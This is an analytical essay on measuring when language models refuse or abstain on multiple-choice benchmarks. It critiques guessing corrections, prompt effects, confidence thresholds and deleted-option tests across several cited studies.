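InfMLLM refused so few questions that its 23% could easily be far off. The range in the table runs from almost none to about half, so "nearly half" is possible, but at the edge of what the data allow. The model probably knew some of the answers, because blind guessing on 25 questions would give 11 or more right answers only about 3% of the time. These ranges treat the averages as one run of independent questions. Averaging five runs removes some of the luck, so the real uncertainty may be a little smaller, but the runs used the same questions, so five runs of 25 refusals give much less information than 125 separate refusals.

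The bigger problem is that the formula assumes a respondent either knows the answer or guesses blindly. More than fifty years ago, the psychometrician Frederic Lord called this assumption "usually totally implausible" for people, and he proposed a different one in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (1974). A person or model can often rule out some of the options. InfMLLM would also have scored 42% if it had known none of the answers but could rule out two wrong options on 70% of the refused questions. The second pass cannot distinguish this from knowing 23% of the answers outright.

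Uneven guessing causes trouble too. A model that favors the letter A will still average 25% if the tester shuffles the options, but shuffling doesn't help if the content of a wrong option attracts it. MM-SAP's wrong options are meant to be plausible, so a model without the answer may fall for them and score below 25%. Replacing the quarter in the formula with a general floor $g$ gives

$$k = \frac{s - g}{1 - g}.$$

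If the true floor was 15%, InfMLLM knew the answers to about 32% of the questions it refused. If the floor was 35%, because some wrong options were easy to spot, the share was about 11%. A tester could roughly estimate the floor by asking the same questions without the picture, which would show how much the options alone reveal about the answer.

The formula gives a negative share when a model scores below the floor, as Qwen-VL-Max does. Qwen-VL-Max refused about 11 questions, so its low score could be bad luck. It could also come from misinformation, where a respondent is convinced of a wrong answer and does worse than by guessing.

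### Exam questions left blank

The formula comes from exams for people. Koball (1988), in *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, dates its use to the early 1900s, and *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* still treats it as one of the three most frequently described ways to score single-choice questions. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as

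$$FS = R - \frac{W}{C - 1},$$

where $R$ is the number of right answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $C$ the number of options. Questions left blank count for nothing. Divided by the number of questions answered, this is the same as $k$. For the questions that InfMLLM had refused, it gives $10.6 - 14.4/3$, or about 6.

Frary calls the name "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer, because the corrected score doesn't estimate what someone would have scored without guessing. An examinee who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions, but can rule out one wrong option on each, will average 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones by guessing among the other three. The formula gives a score of 1⅔, but without guessing the examinee would have scored 0. The 23% for InfMLLM may likewise reflect partly or entirely partial knowledge.

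Exam researchers wanted to know whether people leave a question blank only when they would have to guess at random. If so, they should score at chance when made to answer the questions they left blank. Several teams tested this, and their results conflict.

Lawrence Cross and Frary ran such a test in 1977. According to Frary's summary, they had the same people take a test under both sets of rules. Examinees could leave questions blank under formula scoring, but were supposed to answer everything under number-right scoring, which counts only correct answers. They did better than chance on the questions they had left blank, and their gains were related to their personality. In the same year, Glenn Rowley and Ross Traub published data suggesting that people can beat chance even on questions they believe they know nothing about.

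William Angoff and William Schrader came to the opposite conclusion in 1984. They compared large, equivalent groups given different instructions and saw no reason to believe that answers to the omitted questions would be right more often than chance. Two years later, Mark Albanese reanalyzed their data and estimated a success rate above chance in one phase of the study. He also raised concerns about volunteer subjects and contamination between the treatments.

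When separate groups take the test, researchers have to estimate how people would have done on the questions they left blank. They can count the correct answers if the same people answer those questions later, but the examinees may remember the questions or have thought about them in the meantime. Frary illustrates the relation between the two scoring methods by imagining that examinees forget the first sitting "through some magic". A tester can get the same effect with a model by starting a new conversation.

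In a study by Ronald Harden and colleagues, 85 candidates attempted all the questions, including those on which they would have chosen "don't know". Goldik (2011), in *Abandoning Negative Marking*, reports that 62 gained marks and 23 lost marks. If the penalties for wrong answers cancel out the marks from lucky ones, about as many blind guessers should lose marks as gain them, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely. Goldik also gives success rates of 75% for educated guesses and 65% for wild ones. Blind guessing would average 50% even with only two options, so the candidates evidently used some knowledge in their wild guesses.

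Replacing refusals with guesses would raise the number of correct answers even if every guess was blind, so only a comparison with chance can show that the students knew something. Dutch medical students who chose the question mark in a progress test also had to mark the option they thought most correct. *The progress test of medicine* reports that the percentage of correct answers was higher when these choices replaced the question marks. It takes this as support for the idea that forcing an answer brings out partial knowledge, but the rise alone is weak evidence for that.

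On balance, the exam studies suggest that people often know something about the questions they skip. Frary reached the same conclusion from the wider literature. Among the models, InfMLLM resembles the students who beat chance on skipped questions, and GPT-4V resembles an examinee who skips only questions they would have to guess blindly. But students skip questions because they lose marks for wrong answers, and their instructions usually explain this. The standard MM-SAP prompt only tells the model to answer with the letter of an option and doesn't mention marks, so how readily a model refuses depends on its training.

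### Settling in advance what a model knows

A tester can find out beforehand which questions the model can answer, instead of asking again after a refusal. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* for Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta. They took questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and sampled ten free-form answers to each. A script counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, a method that agrees with human judges about 90% of the time on this dataset.

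They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. By this standard, the model knew 45% of the 11,313 test questions. They labeled the training questions the same way. They then paired each known question with one of the model's own correct answers and each unknown question with a sentence declining to answer. They used the resulting "Idk" ("I don't know") dataset to train the model to refuse.

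With these labels, Cheng and colleagues could sort the trained model's behavior into the four states without a second pass. After training on the example answers alone, the model gave these results:

| | Share of test questions |
|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 28.57% |
| Refused, labeled unknown | 46.19% |
| Refused, labeled known | 19.24% |
| Answered wrongly | 6.00% |

The model refused 65% of the questions, and 29% of its refusals were of questions labeled as known. The 29% figure needs almost no correction for guessing, because a model is unlikely to guess the answer to a trivia question correctly ten times in a row without seeing any options.

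The strict threshold creates a different problem. Suppose a model gets a question right 90% of the time. It has only a 35% chance of answering correctly all ten times, so the question will probably be labeled unknown. If it is, refusing always earns credit, while answering earns credit 90% of the time. With MM-SAP's second pass, refusing would earn credit only 10% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues report that the sum of correct answers and correct refusals rose as they raised the threshold, and interpret this as the model getting better at telling what it knows. But a higher threshold labels more questions as unknown, so more refusals count as correct. The sum can therefore rise even if the model is no better at recognizing its own errors.

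The mix of labels has a large effect on scores for Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries on which the researchers tested their models without further training. With the same threshold, 75.35% of these questions counted as unknown, so a model that refused every question would have scored 75.35%, higher than the best trained model's 72.30%. On TriviaQA, refusing every question would have scored 54.95%, well below the best trained model's 78.96%.

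Labels made in advance also apply only to one model at one time. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for Mistral-7B, an open model of similar size. Llama then refused 78% of the questions, and it had known the answers to 35% of those it refused. Even labels made for the right model describe it as it was before training, and training can change what it can answer. A second pass instead puts the question to the same model that refused it.

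MM-SAP's second pass also requires far fewer answers than repeated sampling. It needs one additional answer for each refusal, while sampling ten answers to every training and test question takes nearly a million. But repeated sampling measures how reliably the model can answer each question, including those it doesn't refuse.

### Checking the answered questions

MM-SAP has no such measure for the questions that a model answers, although most lucky guesses occur there. The guessing formula estimates one lucky right answer for every three wrong ones. GPT-4V gave 70.8 wrong answers, which implies about 24 lucky guesses among its 223 correct answers. InfMLLM made about 54 lucky guesses by the same estimate, a third of its 162 apparent known knowns. Its second pass added only about 5.

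A more even-handed test would ask all 350 questions several times without the refusal option, shuffling the remaining four options each time. The shuffling is necessary because Wang and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, where a model normally gives the same answer to the same input. The tester would count a question as known if the model picked the correct option in all or nearly all of the repeats. With five independent repeats, the chances of passing would be as follows.

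| Chance of a right answer on each repeat | All five right | At least four right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guess) | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 50% (two options ruled out) | 3% | 19% |
| 90% (nearly sure) | 59% | 92% |

Requiring five right answers removes almost all blind guesses, but it also rejects four in ten of the questions that the model gets right 90% of the time. Requiring four keeps most of these questions but lets through more partial knowledge. Neither rule filters out a consistent hunch. A model that always picks the most famous landmark on the list will pass whenever that is the right answer, regardless of the order of the options.

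Wang and colleagues already had some of the data for this from their five shuffled runs, and could have counted how many questions each model got right in all five. But those runs still included the refusal option. Only asking all 350 questions again without it would show whether removing it changes the answers a model gave when it could refuse.

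## What happens when a refusal option is added

Researchers can repeat the whole test instead of only the refused questions, running it with and without the refusal option, or with and without advice on when to use it. Comparing the two runs shows how much of a model's refusing comes from the test's setup.

In a small early example, Wang and colleagues added one sentence to MM-SAP's prompt for three models, telling them to decline when unsure. The refusal option was there both times, so only the wording changed. GPT-4V's refusals on the unanswerable questions rose from 77.25% to 87.00%, while its correct answers on the basic questions fell from 63.20% to 58.85%, a gain of 39 correct refusals and a loss of about 17 correct answers. InfMLLM-7b's refusals on the unanswerable questions rose from 38.05% to 56.35%, although it had learned nothing new about images, and its correct answers on the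 basic questions fell from 70.10% to 64.90%.

### True/False puzzles with a third choice

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* reports a larger experiment on three lightweight commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each model judged 500 conclusions from FLD, a set of computer-generated logic puzzles, and 500 from FOLIO, whose premises people wrote in ordinary English. Half of the conclusions were true and half false. The models did one run with only True and False as options and another with a third option added, "Unknown" for FLD and "Uncertain" for FOLIO.

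The first three columns of figures below are published, in percent. The last two were calculated from them.

| | Right without the option | Right with the option | Refused | Right among answered | Guessed without the option (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 92 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 | 76 | 76 |
| Gemini, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 | 88 | 47 |
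| DeepSeek, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 | 94 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 | 93 | 32 |
| Gemini, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 | 94 | 24 |

When a refusal option was added, the models on average refused 34.5% of the puzzles and lost 19.8 points of accuracy. The researchers call this "Abstention Inflation" and argue that genuine uncertainty can't explain it, because if only uncertainty drove refusals, adding the option shouldn't change accuracy much.

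That argument does not account for guessing. With two choices, a blind guess is right half the time, so a model with accuracy $a$ would be guessing on a share $2(1-a)$ of the puzzles. For the average accuracy of 79.4%, this is about 41%, and half of those guesses would be right. A model that refused only the puzzles it would otherwise have guessed on would therefore lose about 20.6 points of accuracy, slightly more than these models lost. In all six rows, the refusal rate is below the estimated share of guesses. GPT-5.4-nano's high refusal rate of 69.4% is consistent with its accuracy of 61.9% without the option, which is only 12 points above chance.

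The refusals also reduced wrong answers from 20.6% of the puzzles to about 6%. If the models had refused the same number of puzzles at random, wrong answers would have fallen only to about 13.5%.

The four-option questions give better evidence that refusals depend on something other than knowledge. The researchers added "Unknown" as a fifth option to 500 questions from each of four exam-style sets. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average, and no model refused more than 7.4% of any set. This is partly because the models had few questions to refuse. On ARC, a set of science questions, they got 94% to 99% right without the option. But on LogiQA, a harder set of logic questions from Chinese civil-service exams, GPT-5.4-nano got only 50.6% right without the option, which corresponds to knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. With the option, it refused 5.6% and got 44%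 wrong. The same model refused 69.4% of the FLD puzzles, so its refusal rate is a poor measure of how much it knows unless the type of question is held constant.

These results may not apply to the public versions of the models. A partner company ran the tested models on its own hardware, and according to a note in the paper, they performed very differently from the public versions.

### What "Unknown" means in a logic puzzle

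The two True/False prompts differed in their question as well as their list of choices. Without the refusal option, the model had to decide whether the FLD conclusion was true or false. With it, the model had to decide whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined given the facts". In logic, "undetermined" is a real answer, meaning that the facts neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out. A model that picks "Unknown" may therefore be giving a wrong answer to the puzzle rather than expressing doubt about its own ability.

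The four-option prompts had no such change in the instruction, and "Unknown" has no comparable meaning when an exam question lists four candidate answers. This could explain much of the difference between the two kinds of test, but so could the number of options or the subject matter. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to ask factual questions in True/False form, or change the instruction without adding the option. They did rule out the answer format, since relabeling True, False and Unknown as A, B and C changed refusal rates by at most 6.3 points.

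When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with random words, "Triangular" and "Cerulean", the models chose them almost as often, and refusal rates shifted by at most 6.2 points. One model explained that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers attribute the refusals to the presence of an extra option and consider its meaning irrelevant. But the instruction still asked whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined, and the model still had three choices, so a human reader would also work out that "Cerulean" stood for undetermined. The result shows that models can infer a label's meaning from the rest of the prompt. To show that meaning is irrelevant, the researchers would also have had to remove the word "undetermined" from the instruction.

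The synonyms "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" made no significant difference either. The models used them in the same way, even though "Indeterminate" literally describes the puzzle and "I don't know" describes the model. A tester therefore can't rely on the wording of a refusal option to establish what a model's choice of it means.

After each refusal, the researchers asked the model whether it had given up because the puzzle was too hard or refused because the information was insufficient. The models gave insufficient information as the reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every puzzle had a provable answer. The researchers treat this as a failure of introspection, in which the model denies an ability that it has. A simpler explanation is that the models had concluded that the facts didn't settle the question, which the prompt had defined as grounds for refusing, and repeated this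 conclusion when asked.

One of the published examples fits this explanation. An FLD puzzle asks whether "Kendra is presidential" follows from a list of facts. Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano linked five facts into a proof and answered True. With the option, it found the rule that would settle the question, didn't see the rule's condition stated in the list, and picked "Unknown". The condition could have been derived from other facts, and the model did derive it when it had to answer. The option seems to have let the model stop searching too early here.

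In another published example, the answer key may be wrong. The premises imply that Jack is human and state that he "is either a human or a phone". The key lists "Jack is a thing and an iPhone" as false, which is right only if "either … or" means he can't be both. If he can be both, Jack could be an iPhone, and GPT-5.4-nano's answer of "Uncertain" was correct.

The researchers also gave the models 300 puzzles from each set whose conclusions really were undetermined. The models chose the third option for 85.1% of these, compared with 34.5% of the puzzles that had an answer. They could therefore tell the two groups apart fairly well, but with a bias towards "undetermined". This is a different ability from knowing which solvable puzzles they would get wrong.

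### How many refused puzzles the models could solve

On the second pass, the models got about 66% of the refused puzzles right. After correcting for guessing, the paper's appendix puts the share they could solve at only about 32%, and their results on the other two thirds are consistent with guessing. The paper concludes that models answer most refused questions correctly once the option is gone, but it bases this on the uncorrected figure.

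The 32% is an average, and forced accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% depending on the model and the set of puzzles, which corresponds to a solvable share of about 5% to 67%. The lowest accuracy came from GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, the combination with the most frequent refusals. The paper presents this combination as its clearest case against genuine uncertainty, but the model's forced answers there were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses.

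Even 32% may be too high as an estimate of what the models could do in the first run. The second pass ruled out "undetermined" by telling the model that the puzzle could be reasoned out, but it also told the model to pay more attention and gave it another attempt in the same conversation, with its earlier reasoning still visible.

The accuracy figures provide a check that doesn't rely on the hint. With the refusal option, the models' accuracy fell by 19.8 points and they refused 34.5% of the puzzles. If the option didn't change their other answers, they had answered about 57% of the refused puzzles correctly without it. After correction for guessing, this means they could solve about 15% of the refused puzzles. So between a seventh and a third of the refusals seem to have been unknown knowns.

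The researchers make a stronger claim, that the model's written reasoning and its middle layers preserve the correct answer until the last layers override it. They used a smaller language model to extract the conclusion from each piece of reasoning. Across all puzzles, it failed to recover the correct answer from 34.4% of the texts without the refusal option and 37.0% with it, a much smaller change than the drop in accuracy. But for the puzzles that the models refused, 40.6% of the texts pointed to the correct answer and 37.4% to the opposite one, which is close to the even split that guessing would produce. The researchers acknowledge in the appendix that the texts alone don't establish the claim.

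The models tended to refuse the same puzzles repeatedly. When the researchers repeated the refused puzzles three times with the option still available, the models refused all three times in 66.1% of cases. If every puzzle had been equally likely to draw a refusal each time, the figure would have been 8.2%. This rules out random noise but not genuine doubt, which would also make a model keep refusing the same puzzles. The models also refused FLD puzzles with longer proofs more often, as one would expect if doubt played a part, but refusal rates could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps.

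### Instruction tuning and model size

A base model only continues text. Developers usually turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which means training it on examples of requests and good replies. The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4, an open model family from Google, at four sizes. At the two smaller sizes, tuning raised both accuracy and refusals. On FLD, refusals on puzzles that had an answer rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. At the two larger sizes, tuning still raised accuracy but barely changed refusals.

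Tuning affected refusals less in larger models. As size increased, the tuned models refused fewer puzzles, while the base models refused more.

The researchers suggest that the training examples are responsible. If a refusal earns the same approval whether the question has no answer or is merely difficult, training doesn't teach the model to distinguish the two. They didn't test this by changing the examples. They also measured how strongly each layer favored "UNKNOWN" over the two real answers in three versions of Olmo-3-7B, another open model. In the last eight layers, listing the option raised the log-odds of "UNKNOWN" by an average of 13.9 in the instruction-tuned version and 4.7 in the base version, but only 0.63 in a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning made this model much more responsive to the option. The measurement doesn't show that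 a correct answer was present in the earlier layers, because the researchers never tried to read True or False from them.

### Confidence measured before the option appears

To find out whether refusals follow confidence, researchers need to measure confidence before the model has the chance to refuse. Kumaran and colleagues did this in the experiment in which GPT-4o refused 56.6% of 1,000 factual questions. In the run without the refusal option, they recorded the probability the model gave to the answer it picked. They rescaled these probabilities using a separate set of 1,000 questions, so that answers given with 70% confidence, for example, would be right about 70% of the time. The rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers from least to most confident.

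They ran the same experiment on three other models. The table's figures for accuracy on answered questions are calculated from the published counts, and they differ from the published 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen.

| | Right without the option | Right with it | Wrong with it | Refused | Right among answered | Estimated cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
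| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

DeepSeek and Qwen scored within two points of each other without the refusal option, but with it DeepSeek refused nearly twice as many questions as Qwen. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, refused only 4%, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. Including Llama, refusal rates under the same prompt ranged from 4% to 82%.

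Within each model, confidence helped to predict which questions it would refuse. The analysis amounts to fitting a curve of the form

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t - c)/\tau}},$$

where $c$ is the confidence from the first run, $t$ is the cut-off at which the model is as likely to refuse as to answer, and $\tau$ sets how gradual the change is. For GPT-4o, $\tau$ was about 0.2, and an increase of 10 points in confidence lowered the chance of a refusal by about 12 points. The cut-off itself is less certain. Kumaran and colleagues report 77%, but the coefficients they list for the version with confidence alone give about 56%.

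On a common scale, confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect as any of the other possible causes tested, such as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, and how easily Wikipedia articles on the subject could be found. Even so, confidence left most of the variation unexplained. For GPT-4o, confidence alone reached 0.106 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, and difficulty alone reached 0.019.

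A separate query showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings helped predict refusals in all four models beyond what the probabilities could predict. Combining them with all the other measures raised the fit for GPT-4o to 0.215. Yet the ratings were poor at identifying errors. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher rating only 53% to 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. For the rescaled probabilities, the figure was 63% to 75%.

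A model can therefore base its refusals on confidence and still refuse the wrong questions. This helps explain why GPT-4o's accuracy on answered questions rose by only about five points even though it refused more than half of the test. If its other answers stayed the same, GPT-4o had been right on about 60% of the questions it later refused, compared with 50% for Gemma, 59% for Qwen and 66% for DeepSeek. If guesses were right 25% of the time, the models would have known a third to a half of the answers they withheld. But if the models could always rule out two wrong options, as in the Rosenblatt Award question, guesses would be right 50% of the time and the models would have known between zero and about 31% of those answers, similar to the range for the True/False puzzles.

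The forced answers to refused questions were also less stable. Qwen's top option, excluding refusal, stayed the same across the two runs for 90.4% of the questions it answered and 76.7% of those it refused. For DeepSeek, the figures were 91.7% and 67.4%. A second pass over the refused questions therefore targets those where a model's answer is most likely to depend on the prompt.

The prompt's false warning that some questions might have no correct answer makes these refusals hard to interpret. A refusal may have meant "none of these", even when the model rated one answer above the others. The warning should also lower the confidence of a model that accepts it. If the model gives an answer an 80% chance of being right when the list contains the correct one, a 25% chance that the list doesn't should reduce that to 60%. The warning and the refusal option were added together, so the experiment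 can't show how many refusals the option alone would have produced.

### Changing the confidence and the cut-off

Confidence and refusal could be correlated because both depend on something else, such as a feature of the questions that the other measures missed. Kumaran and colleagues therefore altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it was answering. They took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with a large margin between its best answer and the refusal option, and 25 with a small margin. They used the difference in average activity between the two groups as a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activity while it answered 500 other questions.

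Gemma refused 28.2% of these questions without intervention. Pushing its activity towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%, and pushing it towards low confidence increased it to 66.5%. Accuracy on answered questions was 53.7% with the high-confidence push and 59.2% with the low-confidence push. So Gemma was right on about 51% of the additional questions it answered with the high-confidence push compared with the low-confidence one. This is not much worse than 59.2%, so the intervention mostly changed how cautious the model was.

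Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. This split is less informative than it looks, because they measured the shift by how far the best real option gained on the refusal option. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so this measure is very close to the decision it is meant to explain. They also used the margin between the best real option and the refusal option to choose the two groups of questions, so the direction could represent readiness to refuse as well as doubt about the answer. The experiment does show that internal activity associated with this margin causes refusals.

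In the last part of the study, the prompt told the model to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be right, and to refuse if the estimate fell below a stated percentage, which ranged from 0 to 100. A model with 80% confidence in an answer should therefore start refusing when the stated percentage passes 80. At that confidence, the fitted switching points, where a model refused about half the time, were about 76 for DeepSeek, 67 for Qwen, 54 for Gemma and 46 for GPT-4o. All four models refused more often as the stated percentage rose, as instructed, but they switched to refusing too early, GPT-4o by the widest margin.

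The instructions worked only if the wording suited the model. With the prompt used for the other three models, Gemma refused fewer than 5% of the questions until the stated limit reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and used the one that made Gemma refuse every question at a limit of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 made Gemma refuse more than 80% of the questions at that limit. Every version stated the same rule, so Gemma's low refusal rate with the original prompt isn't evidence that it was confident.

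### Prompt artifact or use of confidence

The True/False study describes refusals as a surface pattern that models have learned to imitate, while Kumaran and colleagues describe them as a form of self-monitoring. Both can be partly right, because the prompt can affect how cautious a model is while confidence affects which questions it refuses. The next table uses the curve fitted to GPT-4o to show how this would work. It keeps $\tau$ at 0.2 and compares the reported cut-off of 77% with an illustrative one of 57%.

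| Confidence in the answer | Chance of refusing, cut-off 77% | Chance of refusing, cut-off 57% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 16% |
| 70% | 59% | 34% |
| 40% | 86% | 70% |

Changing the prompt to raise the cut-off from 57% to 77% makes the model refuse more often at every level of confidence, including on questions it would probably get right. In that sense, the additional refusals are artifacts of the prompt. But with either prompt, the model is more likely to refuse questions it is less sure of.

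Much of the evidence is consistent with this explanation. Rewording the prompt changed the refusal rates of InfMLLM and Gemma considerably. In the True/False study, accuracy on answered questions rose from 79% to about 91% when the models could refuse, which couldn't have happened if they had refused out of a habit unrelated to the puzzles. GPT-5.4-nano refused 69.4% of one set and 5.6% of another, which may be because the two prompts led to different cut-offs. Misplaced confidence on the exam questions could also explain the difference, but the researchers didn't measure the model's confidence on either set.

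The curve doesn't capture everything that predicts a refusal, however. After Kumaran and colleagues accounted for both measures of confidence, Gemma's internal activity in the run without the refusal option still predicted which questions it would refuse when it had the option. Given one refused and one answered question, the remaining signal picked out the refused one about 77% of the time. Difficulty, topic and the probabilities of the other options explained little of it, and the researchers don't know what it represents. It could be a form of doubt that neither measure captures, or a learned response to certain kinds of answer options.

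An experiment could separate these influences by varying the refusal option and the instruction independently. One group of prompts would add only the option, another only a warning about wrong answers, and a third both. An earlier run with neither would measure the model's confidence. If the wording changed only the confidence cut-off for refusing, the model would refuse nearly all the same questions under a strict prompt as under a mild one, plus some others. If the wording changed what a refusal meant, as "undetermined" may have done in the logic puzzles, the model would refuse different questions under the two prompts.

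## Questions with no right option

A tester can mark refusals in a single pass if every model should refuse the questions. MM-SAP's unanswerable set consists of such questions, and other tests make them by deleting the right option from ordinary exam questions.

As in Abstain-QA, though, a correct refusal doesn't show whether the model recognized that the right answer was missing, didn't know the answer, or refuses most questions anyway.

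### Deleting the right option

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the right option from ten-option mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam set. The model could pick one of the nine remaining options or write "ABSTAIN". They instructed it to reason first and to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The prompt also gave the scoring, which was 4 points for a correct answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. No model could earn the 4 points, but omitting them from the prompt would have revealed that the right option was missing.

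A question can still have a right option after the one in the answer key is deleted. For example, one question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The answer key has 1:04, but 15:60 is also an option and is also correct. Kim and Jung used ChatGPT and Gemini to look for such cases and made the final decisions themselves. Of 1,237 questions, they dropped 72 that had another defensible option and 47 with doubtful answer keys, which left 1,118.

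Each model also answered the original questions three times, with all ten options and no way to abstain. This let the researchers look separately at the questions that a model got right every time. All values in the table are percentages, and the last column was calculated from the published figures.

| | Right with all ten options | Refused after deletion | Picked an option after deletion, solved questions only | Refused after deletion, remaining questions (estimate) |
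|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 88.4 | 10.2 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 79.3 | 19.4 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 35 |

The paper labels the first three columns Acc, AR (abstention rate) and CIFR. CIFR is the rate of "invalid forced choices" on solved questions, although the model did not have to choose an option. GPT-5 solved 1,080 questions in every run, and after the right option was deleted, it picked a wrong one on about 110 of them.

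Accuracy was a poor guide to how often a model refused. Claude Sonnet 5 was less than two points behind GPT-5 in accuracy on the original questions, but nine points behind in refusal rate after the right option was deleted. Gemini 3.0 Flash refused more often than either, at 90.1%, with an accuracy of 96.2%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, seems to do almost as well at 89.0%, but this figure excludes responses without a usable answer. The model failed to finish 21% of its responses when the right option was missing, compared with 6% when it was present. Counting every unusable response as a failure would lower its refusal rate to about 68%.

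Screening the questions reduced GPT-5's rate of wrong picks on solved questions from 13.5% to 10.2%, so flawed questions inflate this rate. Some of the remaining wrong picks may also be defensible answers that the screening missed.

The results were weaker on 340 MMLU questions from various subjects, which had three options left after the deletion. GPT-5-mini got 94.0% of the originals right but refused only 53.5% after the deletion, and it picked a wrong option on 42.2% of the questions it had solved. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 75.9%, 59.7% and 32.7%. Kim and Jung caution against reading this as a comparison between subjects, because the two sets also differ in size and in the number of options. Outside mathematics, an option can be partly right, so deleting the best one may leave another that is defensible. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes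 that models generally choose the least wrong option without treating it as the only correct one.

### The second pass in reverse

Kim and Jung analyze only questions the model answered correctly, and they remove the correct option from each. The second pass, by contrast, starts with questions the model refused to answer and removes the refusal option. Kim and Jung's method finds cases where the model picked a wrong option despite knowing enough to reject every option.

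Requiring three correct answers also removes most lucky guesses. A model guessing blindly among ten options would be right three times in a row only once in a thousand attempts on average. The requirement works less well for the GPT-4.1 models, because the researchers ran them at temperature zero, where a lucky guess is likely to repeat.

All nine models refused the questions they had solved more often than the rest. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, refused 54.5% of its solved questions and about 35% of the others. If the models refused because they doubted their own knowledge, they should have refused the solved questions less often.

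The prompt is partly responsible, since it told the models to abstain when no option was correct, not when they were unsure. But when Kim and Jung tried the instruction "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN," GPT-4.1-nano refused 35% of the questions it had solved and only about 19% of the others. One possible reason is that wrong options in a mathematics test are often the results of common mistakes, so a model that makes one of these mistakes gets an answer that is on the list and chooses it instead of abstaining.

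So a correct refusal in this test is often a sign that the model knew the answer, and it can't simply count as a known unknown.

### When refusing is the best bet

Kim and Jung describe abstaining as the choice that maximizes the score. This is true for anyone who knows that the right option has gone, but the model has to judge that for itself. If it gives an option a chance $p$ of being right, picking that option earns on average

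$$4p - (1 - p) = 5p - 1,$$

which is above zero whenever $p$ is more than one in five. A model that hasn't noticed the deletion and is 90% sure of a wrong option should therefore pick it. Its mistake is in the mathematics, not in the decision to answer.

The number of options also affects whether a model should guess. Suppose a model has no idea of the answer and assumes that one of the options must be right. In the mathematics test, each of the nine options has a one in nine chance, so the model should refuse even though it hasn't noticed anything wrong. On the MMLU questions, each of the three options has a one in three chance, and guessing earns two thirds of a point on average. The model should guess unless it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all three are wrong. Some of the wrong picks on MMLU could therefore be sensible guesses, at least on questions the model couldn't solve.

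A model that has solved a question should rarely give a wrong option a one in five chance, but it can do so even after noticing that its answer is missing. In one published example, GPT-5-mini had to find the smallest number of vertices that guarantees a certain pattern in a graph. It correctly worked out 3 and noted that 3 was not among the choices. It then recalled a better-known problem whose answer is 6, decided that this must be the intended answer and picked it. Picking 6 was a good bet under the scoring rule if the model thought there was a reasonable chance that the answer key contained the same mix-up, but it still broke the instruction to abstain if no choice was correct.

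In another example, the model calculated the sum of an infinite series as 1.58198. After the correct option was removed, it picked 1.618 as the closest. The removed option was 1.581, which is itself slightly misrounded. Choosing the nearest number had given the right answer to the original question, so the model was applying a rule that normally works in such tests.

### Wording and penalties

Kim and Jung varied the penalty for a wrong answer and, separately, the instruction about abstaining. The table shows how often, in percent, four of the models picked a wrong option on questions they had solved.

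| | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure" | "If none … is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |

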